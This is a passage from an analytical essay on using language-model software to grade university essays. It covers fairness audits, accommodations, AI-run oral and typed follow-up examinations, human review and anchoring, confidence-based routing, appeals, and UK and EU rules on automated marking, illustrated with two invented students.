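In *Algorithmic Fairness Audit of an AI Tool for Student Assessment*, Carú and Calderón (2026) examined the grades of 55 engineering students in Chile. Their software, a language model fine-tuned on 1,240 past assignments, had no information about students' backgrounds. Women averaged 5.82 and men 6.61 on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The reported effect size of 0.48 is also inconsistent with the published averages and standard deviations,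 which imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations.

The main problem is that the audit compares raw grades, which a larger class would not have fixed. Without markers' scores for the same 55 assignments, nobody can tell whether the software underrated the women's work or the men's work was better on this occasion. The researchers offer a plausible reason for bias. In the past assignments, 78% of the high-scoring answers were in a terse technical style, which the software may have learned to prefer. Two instructors had already marked 124 other assignments without seeing the software's grades, and having them mark these 55 as well would have tested the idea directly.

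An audit can still miss a gap when a group is small. Suppose the differences between the software's and the markers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 50 second-language writers and 150 others, the gap between groups has a standard error of 1.5 × √(1/50 + 1/150) = 0.24 points, so the 0.8-point gap in Case 1 would be unlikely to arise by chance. With only ten second-language writers, the standard error would be 0.49 points, and the same gap could easily arise by chance. A department with small groups should combine several years of essays before it concludes that there is no problem.

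### When different treatment keeps the meaning the same

Students sometimes need different conditions for their scores to mean the same thing. Barbara Plake, who co-chaired the committee behind the 2014 *Standards*, distinguished accommodations from modifications in a briefing with Camara (2014), *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. An accommodation changes the conditions but keeps the construct, so scores remain comparable. A modification changes the construct, so scores may no longer be comparable. Rodriguez and Thurlow separate the skills a test targets from the skills students need to take it. In the Athens course, arguing from sources is a target skill, while typing and understanding the instructions are access skills. The department specifies in its written statement which skills are targets and which are for access.

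If students write the essay in a two-hour examination, giving a student with dyslexia an extra half hour should not change the construct, because speed is not part of the construct statement. Extra time would change the construct in a test of how quickly a paramedic can calculate a dose. The department can also check whether the time limit affects everyone. If the extra half hour raised dyslexic students' average from 8 to 10 and other students' from 10 to 10.2, it would be removing an obstacle that mainly affects dyslexic students. If it raised both averages by two points, the examination would be too short for everyone, and giving more time only to some students would put the rest at a disadvantage.

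The choice of scorer can undermine this accommodation. A student with more time will probably write more, and the length formula gives 0.75 points for 150 extra words, however little they contribute. Markers would credit the student for finishing the argument, but the software would also add points for length.

Translating the instructions is easier to justify, since a student who misreads the question can't show what they know about Athens. Translating the sources also changes little, because the class already reads Pericles in English, though in a course on ancient Greek it would remove the skill being tested. Letting students write in Spanish might also preserve what the essay measures, but the department would need markers who read Spanish and would have to test the software again, because its agreement with historians on English essays is weak evidence of how well it scores Spanish ones.

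The statement doesn't mention prose, so the department can treat all students the same by ignoring grammar in all 200 essays. Second-language writers will benefit most because they were losing the most marks. If the department ignored grammar only for them, a 13 would measure historical argument for one group and a mixture of argument and prose for the other. A department that wants to assess historical writing, and says so, can't ignore grammar for anyone without changing the construct. Even where grammar is ignored, neither a historian nor a program can give credit for reasoning that the sentences don't make clear.

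Writing "ignore grammar" in the prompt may not be enough, because the direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect on scores in the experiments by Huang, Wang and Hsieh. The department can check by correcting only the grammar in some essays and scoring both versions.

Adding points according to a student's group is harder to defend. In Case 1 the department could make the two averages match by adding the average gap, 0.8, to every second-language writer's score. But a second-language writer whose long essay already earned the full length bonus would also get the points, while Ana, who writes briefly in her first language, would get nothing. Removing length from the formula would help Ana and the second-language writers who share her difficulty, without anyone having to ask which group they belong to.

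## Asking follow-up questions about the submitted work

Removing length from the formula would make the scores fairer to students who write briefly, but they would still be scores for essays, which are evidence about a student only if the student did the thinking behind them. Departments can no longer assume that. *Verifiable judgment* (Villena, 2026) cites a survey in which 94% of British undergraduates used AI for assessed work, up from 88% the year before. That use could range from checking a date to handing in an essay that a model wrote, so the figure doesn't show how many essays lack the student's own thinking.

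Markers can't reliably pick out the affected essays by reading them. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos cite an experiment in which untrained readers did no better than chance at recognising text by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Brief training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. Detection software hasn't solved the problem either. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 because it was wrong so often.

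Some invented numbers show what this does to the evidence. Suppose half of the 200 students understand Athenian democracy. Without AI, 80% of those who understand it write a good essay, and so do 20% of the others. The chance that the writer of a good essay understands the subject is then

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.

If AI raises the proportion who submit a good essay to 90% of students who understand the subject and 70% of those who don't, the chance that a student with a good essay understands the subject falls to 0.45 ÷ 0.80 = 0.56. That is barely more than the 0.50 the department would have assumed before reading the essay. Suppose the department then questions every student in person, and 80% of those who understand the subject answer well, compared with 20% of the others. For a student with a good essay and good answers, the chance rises to 0.84. Nearly all of that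 increase comes from the answers, which alone would have raised the chance to 0.80.

Follow-up questions can also help reveal when students don't understand their own work, a problem that predates chatbots. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites research from 2021 in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automated tests struggled to explain their own code.

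Follow-up questions let the department keep the essay and examine the student on it. The department could instead have students write under supervision, and Ofqual's advice note *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* accepts that effectively supervised work may be less vulnerable to AI misuse. But a two-hour examination can't test what a student can do with a fortnight and a library. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that the English regulator's call to protect the integrity of assessment doesn't mean scrapping coursework.

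Follow-up questions may also provide some of the evidence about process that a finished essay lacks. Clarke and Pearson (2026) argue in *Process and Product* that vivas (oral examinations) show how students think and make decisions in a way that written work generally doesn't. This is true up to a point, but students describe their writing afterwards, and their account may be tidier than what happened. A student might work out why a source mattered only on the morning of the viva. This limitation is acceptable for the Athens department because its statement is about what students can do, not how they wrote the essay.

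### The pilot by Lee, Lee and Kim

Lee and colleagues built follow-up questions into a grading system that runs on the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. An instructor approves or edits the output after each of four steps:

1. The model reads the course material, the syllabus and the assignment, and drafts an analytic rubric with five levels for each criterion and weights that add up to 100.
2. It scores the essay on each criterion and writes a justification.
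3. It drafts up to three questions for the student. Some ask for an example or a citation that would settle a doubtful score. Others ask the student to rephrase an idea or apply it elsewhere, to check that the student can explain it.
4. It receives the essay, the rubric, the first scores and the student's answers, then scores every criterion again and drafts final feedback.

In Lee and colleagues' example, a student supported a claim about Athens with three sources. In the follow-up answer, the student explained how two more sources reinforced the claim, and the evidence score rose from 3 to 4. The final score therefore reflects both the essay and the follow-up answer, and the department should tell students this before they write.

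Nine university instructors from various disciplines tried the system, each with an assignment from their own teaching. They wrote the sample essays and the answers to the follow-up questions themselves, then rated the system from 1 to 5.

| What the instructors rated | Average | Agreed (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric applies the same criteria to all students | 4.3 | 8 |
| Rubric fits the course's aims | 4.4 | 9 |
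| Automated scoring is consistent (fairness) | 4.3 | 8 |
| Automated scoring reflects understanding (construct validity) | 3.7 | 5 |
| Follow-up stage is consistent and transparent (fairness) | 4.6 | 9 |
| Follow-up stage is relevant to the learning objectives | 4.7 | 9 |
| Follow-up stage helps reveal understanding (construct validity) | 3.9 | 7 |
| System contributes to fairness and validity overall | 4.6 | 9 |

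Lee and colleagues conclude that automated scoring secures procedural fairness. They also conclude that the follow-up stage is essential for construct validity and effectively diagnoses superficial reasoning or unverified AI use. The pilot can't support the claim about diagnosis because no students took part, so it included nobody who had submitted an essay they didn't understand.

The validity gain is also very small. No instructor answered below "neutral", so the averages and agreement rates determine how many chose each answer. For automated scoring, four instructors were neutral, four agreed and one strongly agreed. For the follow-up stage, two were neutral, six agreed and one strongly agreed. The 0.2-point rise amounts to two more instructors choosing "agree" over "neutral". If only two instructors rated the stages differently, and each was equally likely to rate the follow-up stage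 higher or lower, both would rate it higher one time in four.

The two validity questions also differed. One asked whether the automated scores reflect a student's actual understanding, and the other asked whether the follow-up stage *helps* reveal it. Someone who doubts the scores can still agree that asking questions helps. Taken at face value, the ratings show a bigger gain in fairness (0.3 points) than in validity, and validity is still the lowest-rated feature of the follow-up stage, which was supposed to provide it. The fairness rating is also hard to trust, because no instructor saw two real students receive different questions.

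In the pilot, nine instructors found the system easy to use and its questions relevant. One called it helpful but hardly decisive, which seems about right. To test the stronger claim, the researchers would need students who wrote with and without AI, and a separate measure of understanding to compare with the scores before and after questioning.

### Ana and Ben answer questions

In the invented course, the software first gives Ana 4 for claim, 3 for evidence and 2 for context, and gives Ben 4, 5 and 4. Suppose the department then asks Ana why anyone should believe the critic of democracy she quotes. She answers that he had reason to exaggerate the assembly's faults but no reason to exaggerate its power. Her evidence score rises to 5 and her context score to 3, for a total of 12.

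Ben has to choose one of his seven sources and explain how it supports his claim. He picks Pericles' funeral speech and repeats that it praises democracy. When asked who was listening, he doesn't know. His evidence score falls to 2 and his context score to 3, for a total of 9.

The order is now right, and the department can point to the answers that changed it. But Ana's score of 12 is still one point too low for a place in the seminar. The questions were also only part of the reason she leads, since rewording the evidence criterion had already put her ahead by 11 to 10. The questions added reasoning that she left out of a short essay, and evidence that Ben can't supply the reasoning missing from his.

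The example assumes that the scorer judges answers better than it judged essays. A program that gives long essays higher scores may do the same for long answers. In the operating systems course that Sarne and colleagues studied, students who typed more in an AI-run examination tended to get higher scores (correlations between 0.37 and 0.44). Lee and colleagues also show the model its own first scores when it scores again, which could pull Ben's second score towards 13. Sarne and colleagues avoided this by using separate copies of a model. One scored the student's code without access to the examination, and another scored the examination without direct access to the code. A fixed formula then combined the two scores, with 75% of the weight on the examination.

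Supervision also matters, because if Ben answers at home, he can paste the questions into a chatbot. A good answer would then be no better evidence than a good essay.

### AI-run examinations with real students

Three university courses show how questioning works when students, not instructors, give the answers. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes the smallest of these courses.

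| | New York University | Bar-Ilan University, Israel | University of Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | AI product management | Operating systems | AI literacy |
| Students | 36, then 37 | 247 | 11 |
| Questions about | The student's project and a case from the course | The student's own code | Course topics and reflections |
| Format | Spoken, at home, with the student's webcam recording | Typed, on a locked-down computer in a room with cameras | Typed, mostly unsupervised practice |
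| Typical or maximum length | 22 and 30 minutes on average | 16 minutes at most | 19 to 30 minutes |
| Counted towards the grade | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cost of the models | $0.29 to $0.96 for grading; about $3.40 for a 30-minute exam with speech at full price | At most $1.37 on average | About $0.27 |

The Bar-Ilan course has the best evidence on whether the answers reveal something that the submitted work doesn't. Students could use AI to write their code. On the final exercise, the examination score was unrelated to the quality of the same student's code (a correlation of −0.07) but was related to the student's average grade across the degree (0.42). Code quality was almost unrelated to that average. This is consistent with the examination measuring the student's own ability, which the code score didn't capture. But the examination could also have rewarded good writing, since students who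 write well tend to have good grades. Allowing for the length of the answers lowered the correlation with average grade only to 0.35, but length is just one part of writing well, and no human examiner questioned the same students.

Consistent regrading can be misleading here. When Sarne and colleagues had the software regrade the same transcripts, its scores barely changed (an ICC of 0.98). But students' scores in two examinations on different exercises correlated at only 0.31, close to the 0.34 that another university found between two five-minute examinations by staff. Some of the difference may be real, because a student can understand one program better than another. But a department that wants to draw conclusions about other questions as well, as the Athens department does, has to count that difference as error. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two examinations would then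 have a reliability of about 0.48, so one short conversation is a weak basis for such conclusions.

At New York University, three models graded each transcript separately, read each other's scores and reasons, and then revised their own. The share of criteria on which all three gave the same score rose from 29% to 74% in the first class and from 49% to 86% in the second. Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than it looks, because graders can persuade each other of a mistake. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the first class, and the instructor's scores were closest to those of the most lenient model. After reading the evidence that the stricter models quoted, the instructor accepted most of the lower scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that this was not a proper validation, which would need experts to grade without seeing the models' scores.

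In Illinois, an AI examiner's questions gave away answers. Challen and Zilles split the work between an interviewer, which talks to the student, and a hidden evaluator, which has the rubric and tells the interviewer what to ask next. The rubric gives full credit only for what students volunteer without detailed prompting. After the semester, a different model regraded 40 conversations and gave the same grade in only 35% of them. The live evaluator had given the top grade 20 times, and the second model gave it twice. Rerunning the original model on whole transcripts produced similar disagreement, so the main cause was that the live evaluator gave students credit for points its own questions had drawn out. The two researchers graded ten of the conversations themselves and agreed with each other on six.

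The same thing could happen to Ben. The question "Doesn't it matter that Pericles was speaking to the families of the war dead?" contains the answer, so Ben only has to agree. Fortune (2026) reported that the New York examiner gave clues to students who stumbled, so more than one system has this problem. Challen and Zilles plan to let the live evaluator steer the conversation but base the grade on a second reading of the whole transcript.

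The money saved depends mostly on staff time. Questioning each of the 200 Athens students for 16 minutes would take a historian 53 hours, before any grading. The Bar-Ilan system needed about 40 hours of a teaching assistant's time over the semester, plus two or three hours to check the topics for each exercise.

In surveys before they got their grades, 70% of respondents in the first New York class and 66% in the second agreed that the examination had tested their actual understanding. Between the two classes, the share who found it more stressful than a written examination fell from 83% to 63%, and the share who considered the examiner fair rose from 33% to 56%. The developers had fixed several faults before the second, but they can't tell which fix helped. More than half of each class would still have preferred a written examination. At Bar-Ilan, students' opinion of the AI examination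 improved after the final exercise, which for most was their second encounter with it, but not after the first encounter.

### Different questions for different students

Questions about a student's own essay can't be the same for everyone, so some students may get harder questions than others. In Lee and colleagues' system, one student might also get three chances to change a score while another gets only one.

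An AI examiner can create differences that nobody intended. Ipeirotis and Rizakos told their AI examiner to pick one of eight cases at random, and it picked the same one in six of the first seven examinations. When they removed that case, it picked another one in 14 of the next 22. The examiner also asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns, and it interrupted students who stopped to think for more than five seconds.

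Speaking adds differences that have nothing to do with history. *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* (Wright and Ji, 2026) warns that universities risk rewarding a gift for talking that they do nothing to develop. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that marking fluency instead of understanding will penalise students who stammer. One international student in New York knew the material but struggled to explain it in English under pressure. The effect of anxiety is less predictable, as some students there with accommodations for anxiety found the AI less stressful than their usual examinations.

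Kane requires the same conditions or equivalent ones, so different questions aren't unfair in themselves. The department has to show that they are equally hard and that they test the same ability. Question templates are a sensible start. Every Athens student could answer the same three, filled in with sources from the student's own essay:

- What can this source not show about Athens?
- How would someone who disagrees with you use it?
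- What would your argument lose without it?

At Bar-Ilan, the software drafted topics from the assignment, and staff removed about 15% of them, including some that students could have addressed from the instructions alone. The model then turned each remaining topic into a question about particular lines of a student's code.

Difficulty is harder to match. One instructor in the pilot by Lee and colleagues wanted the questions to suit each student's level, but students in New York called adaptive questioning unfair and wanted the same difficulty for everyone. The Bar-Ilan examiner starts every student on a medium question, moves up or down after each answer, and lets students who reach a hard question earn a higher score. This scoring is fair only if the extra credit matches the extra difficulty. Designers of adaptive tests usually measure a question's difficulty by trying it on many people,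 which isn't possible for a question written for one essay.

If follow-up questions come from templates, the department can at least check whether different sets are equally hard. Suppose a program randomly assigns each student one of two sets, with 100 students per set, and scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the two groups' average scores has a standard error of 2 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.28 points, so chance would rarely produce a gap of a full point. If the department found one, it could adjust the scores or replace the harder set. A program should make the draw because the model chooses some cases more often than others. NYU Stern now fixes each student's topics before the examination begins and has the examiner ask one question at a time.

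Bar-Ilan gave students 16 minutes, or 19 if they were entitled to extra time, and stopped the clock while the model prepared its next question. Time still ran out in about one in ten sittings. The department should try the questions on a few students first and set a limit that most of them don't reach.

A recording of the examination lets someone else check what hints the examiner gave and whether a low score followed a confusing question. Recording doesn't make two examinations equivalent, but it is needed to find out whether they were.

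Typing is probably the better choice for the Athens course, because the department's statement doesn't mention speech. A typed examination keeps accents and stammers from affecting the scores, though slow typists and second-language writers may still need more time. If all 200 students type, a student who stammers doesn't have to disclose it to get the same conditions as everyone else.

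## Arranging human review, reasons and appeals

Whether or not the scores include answers to follow-up questions, the department has to decide how its historians will use the software's scores. They could check every score, or score the essays separately and compare. They could use the software only to check their own marking, or read only the essays for which the software's score seems uncertain. Ana's and Ben's grades can depend on which arrangement the department chooses, even with the same historians, software and criteria.

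### A historian checks every score

The historian opens Ana's essay, sees the software's score of 9 beside it, and approves or changes the score. But people who see a number before making an estimate tend to choose one close to it, which psychologists call anchoring.

Suppose a historian reading without the software's scores would give Ana 11 and Ben 10, but moves a fraction w of the way towards the software's 9 and 13 after seeing them. Then

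Ana's grade = 11 − 2w

Ben's grade = 10 + 3w

With w = 0, Ana leads by a point. With w = 0.2 they tie. With w = 0.5 Ben leads by 11.5 to 10, so the students are still in the wrong order even though the historian has corrected half of each error.

A value of about a half is plausible. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved 8, and the others saw work with one, which deserved 2. The researchers attributed the 5 at random to a colleague or to an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the score they thought the work deserved. The table shows how far those scores were, on average, from the correct one.

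| Suggested score of 5 | From "a colleague" | From "an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (the work deserved 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (the work deserved 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the suggested score was too harsh, the remaining error was 0.30 points (22%) larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate was imprecise, and the label could have made the error anything from 0.6 points smaller to 0.4 points larger.

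For the Athens department, the 1.4 may matter more than the 22%. The suggested score was off by three points, and teachers could have found the right one by counting correct answers. Yet under either label, the scores they entered were still off by about half that much or more. Goulas and colleagues had no group that graded without a suggested score, so they can't show how much of the remaining error came from seeing the 5.

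It is less clear why the AI label had an effect. Goulas and colleagues estimate that teachers' views of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the effect. But the teachers gave those views after entering their scores, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's. They were also somewhat unwilling to let AI grade, averaging −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5. The label effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, descriptions that fit many people in a university history department. However, the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

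Essays have no answer key, and Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make reviewers lean on the software more or think harder for themselves. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists, by contrast, gave AI predictions too little weight, which partly explains why the predictions did not improve their average performance. They concluded that, unless someone can correct such mistakes, each case should usually go to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help.

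A formal check can therefore satisfy procedure without doing much to improve measurement. The department's log might accurately show that a qualified historian reviewed all 200 essays under the same rules and changed 60 scores. But it would look the same whether the historian had reread each essay or only adjusted the most surprising scores by a point.

Joanna Williamson, in the paper for Ofqual, sees no efficiency gain if a person reviews every response. Jim Dickinson, in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), goes further, arguing that a first pass by software saves time only if the academic doesn't really redo the thinking. That is a little too strong, because checking the sentences that the software quotes is quicker than marking the essay. But the software missed an explanation in Ana's essay, and the historian will find it only by reading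 the parts that weren't quoted.

The department can measure how well its reviewers correct wrong scores. It could take 20 essays that two historians have already marked, raise the agreed score by three points on ten of them, lower it by three on the other ten, and mix them in with the rest as if the scores came from the software. If the reviewers' scores still differ from the agreed scores by 2.8 points on average, the reviewers are correcting almost none of the error. The historians should know that some scores are wrong, though not which ones, and the department must restore the agreed scores before it releases any grades.

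The results would also be useful for training. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers on the Greek experiment, argues that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail.

### Two separate scores

The historian and the software can instead score every essay independently, and a second historian can look at the essays on which they differ. Joanna Williamson observes that this avoids anchoring, but whoever reviews the differences must be able to weigh the merits and likely faults of both scores. In the invented course, the two scores are 11 and 9 for Ana, and 10 and 13 for Ben. A rule that sends every difference of two points or more for review would include both essays. The second historian should mark the essay before seeing the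 two scores and shouldn't learn which came from the software, since the Greek teachers treated the same number differently depending on its label.

This takes longer than having one historian mark everything. At 15 minutes an essay, 200 essays take 50 hours. Suppose the differences between the two scores follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. About a third of the essays, or 64, would then differ by more than two points, and rereading them would take another 16 hours. The total of 66 hours is less than the 100 needed for two historians to each mark every essay, so a department that already marks twice would save time. A department that marks once would spend 16 more hours for a better check.

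Comparing the two scores can't reveal an error they share. If the historian is tired and gives Ben 12 because his fluency is impressive, the software's 13 is close enough that nobody looks again. The department should also track whose essays go to review. If software that favours length keeps disagreeing with historians about second-language writers, those students will wait longer for their grades, although they may also get more careful marking.

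### Software that checks the historian

Under another arrangement, the historian's score is the grade, and the software only picks out scores that look odd. If the software's score differs greatly from the historian's, the essay might go to a second historian, or the marker might get more training. Examination boards in England have little time to mark scripts twice, and usually nobody checks an individual marker's score unless the board selects it for quality control or someone queries the result. The software could therefore check scores that would otherwise go unchecked.

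A biased scorer does less harm here because it can't set a grade, but it still influences which grades people reconsider. Software that favours long essays will query the 10 that a historian rightly gave Ben, but not the 13 that the same historian wrongly gave another long, empty essay. If second readers know that the software queried every essay they receive, they may assume the first score was wrong. The department can avoid that by mixing in some essays chosen at random.

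### Sending only uncertain essays to a person

The largest savings come from letting the software's scores stand unless it reports low confidence in them. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the professional body for assessment technology, describes a project that did this with tens of thousands of responses. The automated scores agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, and people reviewed the responses scored with lower confidence. The arrangement depends on those being the responses the software got wrong, and the association doesn't report whether they were.

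Gold and Coovadia (2026), in *Automated grading and professional accounting education*, tested automated grading on more than 15,000 long answers from a professional accounting examination. Agreement between the software and human markers was fair overall, and most of the software's grades were within one grade of the human one. The software's confidence index predicted accuracy to a statistically significant degree, but too weakly to be of much practical use. Such a weak relationship can be significant in a sample this large. With 15,000 answers, even a correlation of 0.016 would be statistically significant, though it would explain less than a tenth of one percent of the variation.

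Suppose 40 of the 200 Athens scores are wrong by two points or more, and the historians have time to read 50 essays. If they choose the 50 at random, they can expect to find 10 of the wrong scores. If they choose the 50 with the lowest confidence, and confidence only weakly predicts errors, they might find 14. The other 26 students would keep a wrong score, and the department would believe that the software had given those scores high confidence.

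Ana would probably be among the 26. A common way to estimate confidence is to score an essay several times and see how much the scores vary, and the invented software gives her essay a 9 on every run. Repeat runs don't reveal an error that is the same each time, so this method assigns the highest confidence to the most consistent mistakes.

Confidence estimates can work better than this. In *Enhancing Marker Scoring Accuracy through Ordinal Confidence Modelling in Educational Assessments*, Chakravarty, Brenchley and colleagues trained a model to predict whether an automated essay score put a candidate at the right level on the European scale of language ability, meaning the level human markers chose. With a strict cut-off, they could release 47% of the scores, all at the right level. With a looser one, they could release 99%, with at least 95% at the right level. Placing someone at a level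 is easier than giving an exact score, though. Bexte, Horbach and colleagues found in *Scoring with Confidence?* that a cut-off that is safe for one question may be unsafe for the next. The department would need historians' scores for some of its own Athens essays before it could set a cut-off.

Gold and Coovadia also found that serious grading failures were rare and concentrated in particular tasks. This suggests dividing the work by task instead of by confidence. If the software's errors are mostly about evidence, historians could score evidence for all 200 students and leave the other criteria to the software. One of Joanna Williamson's objections to sending only some scripts to people is that those students are in practice assessed by slightly different criteria from everyone else. Dividing the work by criterion would also answer that objection. But Williamson warns that a student might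 then get credit twice for the same merit, so the department would have to say which criterion a well-explained source counts towards.

Whatever it chooses, the department should have historians read a random sample of the essays that only the software scored, and it should decide beforehand what to do if they find a bad score that nobody can explain. If they reread only that essay, they may miss similar errors in others, but rereading all 200 would use up the time the software saved.

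### Notice, reasons and someone who can change the grade

Kane draws a comparison with due process law, which entitles people to notice and a hearing. For a grade, this means Ana learns how the department will score her work, gets reasons she can dispute, and can take the dispute to someone who can change the result.

The student needs to know before she writes the essay that software will score it, what instructions the software will follow, what the historian does with the score, and how and by when she can appeal. She should also know if the score can decide whether she gets a place in the second-year seminar without a person reading the essay.

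A reason is useful to a student only if it makes a specific claim about her essay that could be wrong. She can't do anything with "Evidence: 3, your use of sources could be developed further", because it is true of almost every essay. If the reason is "Evidence: 3, because you don't explain why the critic's complaint supports your claim", she can answer it by pointing to the half-sentence where she explains it. The comment a language model writes may not be what produced its score, so a historian should confirm the reason before the department sends it. The department should also commit to changing the score if the reason is false.

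Whoever hears the appeal should mark the essay before seeing the 9, for the same reasons as in any other review, and should be able to change the grade without asking the person who approved it.

Even a good appeals procedure misses inflated scores, because students appeal scores that are too low, and Ben won't complain about his 13. Suppose the software scores ten essays three points too low and ten others three points too high, and half of the first ten students appeal and win. Fifteen scores are still wrong, and if the seminar has a fixed number of places, some have gone to students with inflated scores. Students who know how the university works are also more likely to appeal. The department can partly correct for these problems by treating a successful appeal as evidence about how the software scores. If Ana wins because the software missed a compressed explanation, someone should reread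 the other short essays, whether or not their writers complained.

### Academic judgement

Students in England and Wales can take complaints about their universities to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but under the Higher Education Act 2004 it can't consider matters of academic judgement. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", so Ana couldn't ask it to decide that her essay deserved 12 instead of 11.

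Dickinson argues that AI marking may weaken this protection. The rule depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. The OIA can examine whether that happened, which is a question of fact, and whether the process was fair. In a case that the OIA summarised in July 2025, an MBA student alleged that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The provider denied it, and the OIA reasonably gave more weight to the marker's account than to a detection tool. A marker can no longer give that account once software is an official part of the marking.

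Wonkhe's article makes a legal argument and cites no ruling against a university, so it is too early to treat the protection as lost. But some review arrangements would be easier to defend than others. A historian who recorded a score of 11 before seeing the software's 9 can show that an expert formed a view, which would be much harder for one who approved 200 scores in an afternoon.

### Rules on automated marking

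Ofqual regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, but not degrees. In September 2023 it told awarding organisations that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explains that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make results unfair. It does see a place for AI in supporting human marking and checking the quality of marking. Ofqual updated the policy on 16 July 2026 but described its regulatory approach as unchanged, according to the notice reprinted in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* by BATOD, a British association of teachers of deaf children. Awarding bodies have to pass these rules on to their centres. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* makes assessors in its centres fully accountable for the marks they give,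 even when they use AI tools.

Ofqual's conditions also require assessors to understand the criteria and apply them accurately and consistently, regardless of who the marker or student is or where the student takes the qualification. The ban on using AI as the sole marker doesn't specify how much a person must do to meet these requirements. Joanna Williamson's paper leaves open what kind and degree of human involvement would be enough, so a board could formally comply with a review that corrects very little.

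Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the organisation must still offer human intervention and a chance to contest it. A final degree result probably has a significant enough effect, but the score for one essay may not unless something important depends on it. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more decisions of this kind, but people keep the right to be told about them, to get a human to intervene and to contest them. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

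A human signature may not be enough to take a grade outside these rules. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a department whose historians nearly always approve the software's score might be making automated decisions, although a court would have to confirm that for grades.

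The EU's AI Act classes software for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 without changing them, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives 2028 as the year when the whole Act takes effect. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. It would cover a program that questions Ben about his sources, but probably not one that scores his essay without interacting with him.

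The Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, the problem the Greek experiment measured. It also exempts some narrow uses, and its preamble gives the example of software that checks, after a teacher has finished grading, whether the teacher departed from their usual pattern. A department that uses software only to question scores its historians have already given may therefore face lighter duties than one that uses it to propose scores.

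### Whether students find AI grading fair

In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?*, Chai, Ma and colleagues (2024) had college students read descriptions of evaluations by a teacher or by an AI algorithm. In the first of three studies, 172 students rated the AI as fairer in all three situations described. The second, with 149 students, suggested that this was because they expected the AI to be more open about its criteria and methods. In the third, with 145, the gap in fairness ratings between teacher and AI shrank when the evaluation came with an explanation.

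These students judged hypothetical systems and received no grades. Chai and colleagues describe algorithms that apply set rules without personal feelings, and students who pictured such a system would naturally expect it to be transparent. A prompted language model isn't, since even experts can't trace how it arrives at its scores. The third study is more useful to the department because it suggests that a historian who explains grades could recover much of the advantage that students gave to the AI.

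By contrast, Dickinson reports that when surveys ask whether academics should be allowed to use AI in marking, students tend to be "vehemently opposed". Dickinson distrusts the question because it doesn't specify what kind of marking is involved, whether a person takes part, or what the university would do with the money it saved. The two results may be compatible, since a student might believe that a rule-following machine would treat everyone alike and still want the person who taught the course to read the essay.

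Neither kind of study can show whether the scores are right. Ben has every reason to consider his 13 fair, and Ana may accept her 9 if she assumes that the software found a weakness she can't see. Students know much more about what they wrote than about the score it deserves, so the department could send each student the reasons for the score and ask whether those reasons describe the essay accurately. If Ana replies that the software overlooked her explanation of the critic, a historian can check that against the text.

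## Deciding whether to use the system

If a historian agrees with Ana that the invented software missed her explanation, that finding will add to the department's mixed results. The software is perfectly consistent, but it also rewards length and underrates second-language writers.

An excellent result for consistency shouldn't offset the other results, since it doesn't reduce the length error. Because the same results can be good enough for one use but not another, the department will decide better if it writes down, before running the checks, what it wants to use the scores for and which results would rule that use out.

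### Stakes and the software's share of the grade

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, hold that automated scores need more evidence, and better evidence, as the stakes rise. (This is David Williamson, who also listed the four claims about a machine's scores.) Software that marks alone must match the construct much more closely than software whose score counts alongside a person's. Bennett and Zhang, whom Joanna Williamson quotes, add that it matters how much of the final result depends on the automated score. A rough calculation shows why:

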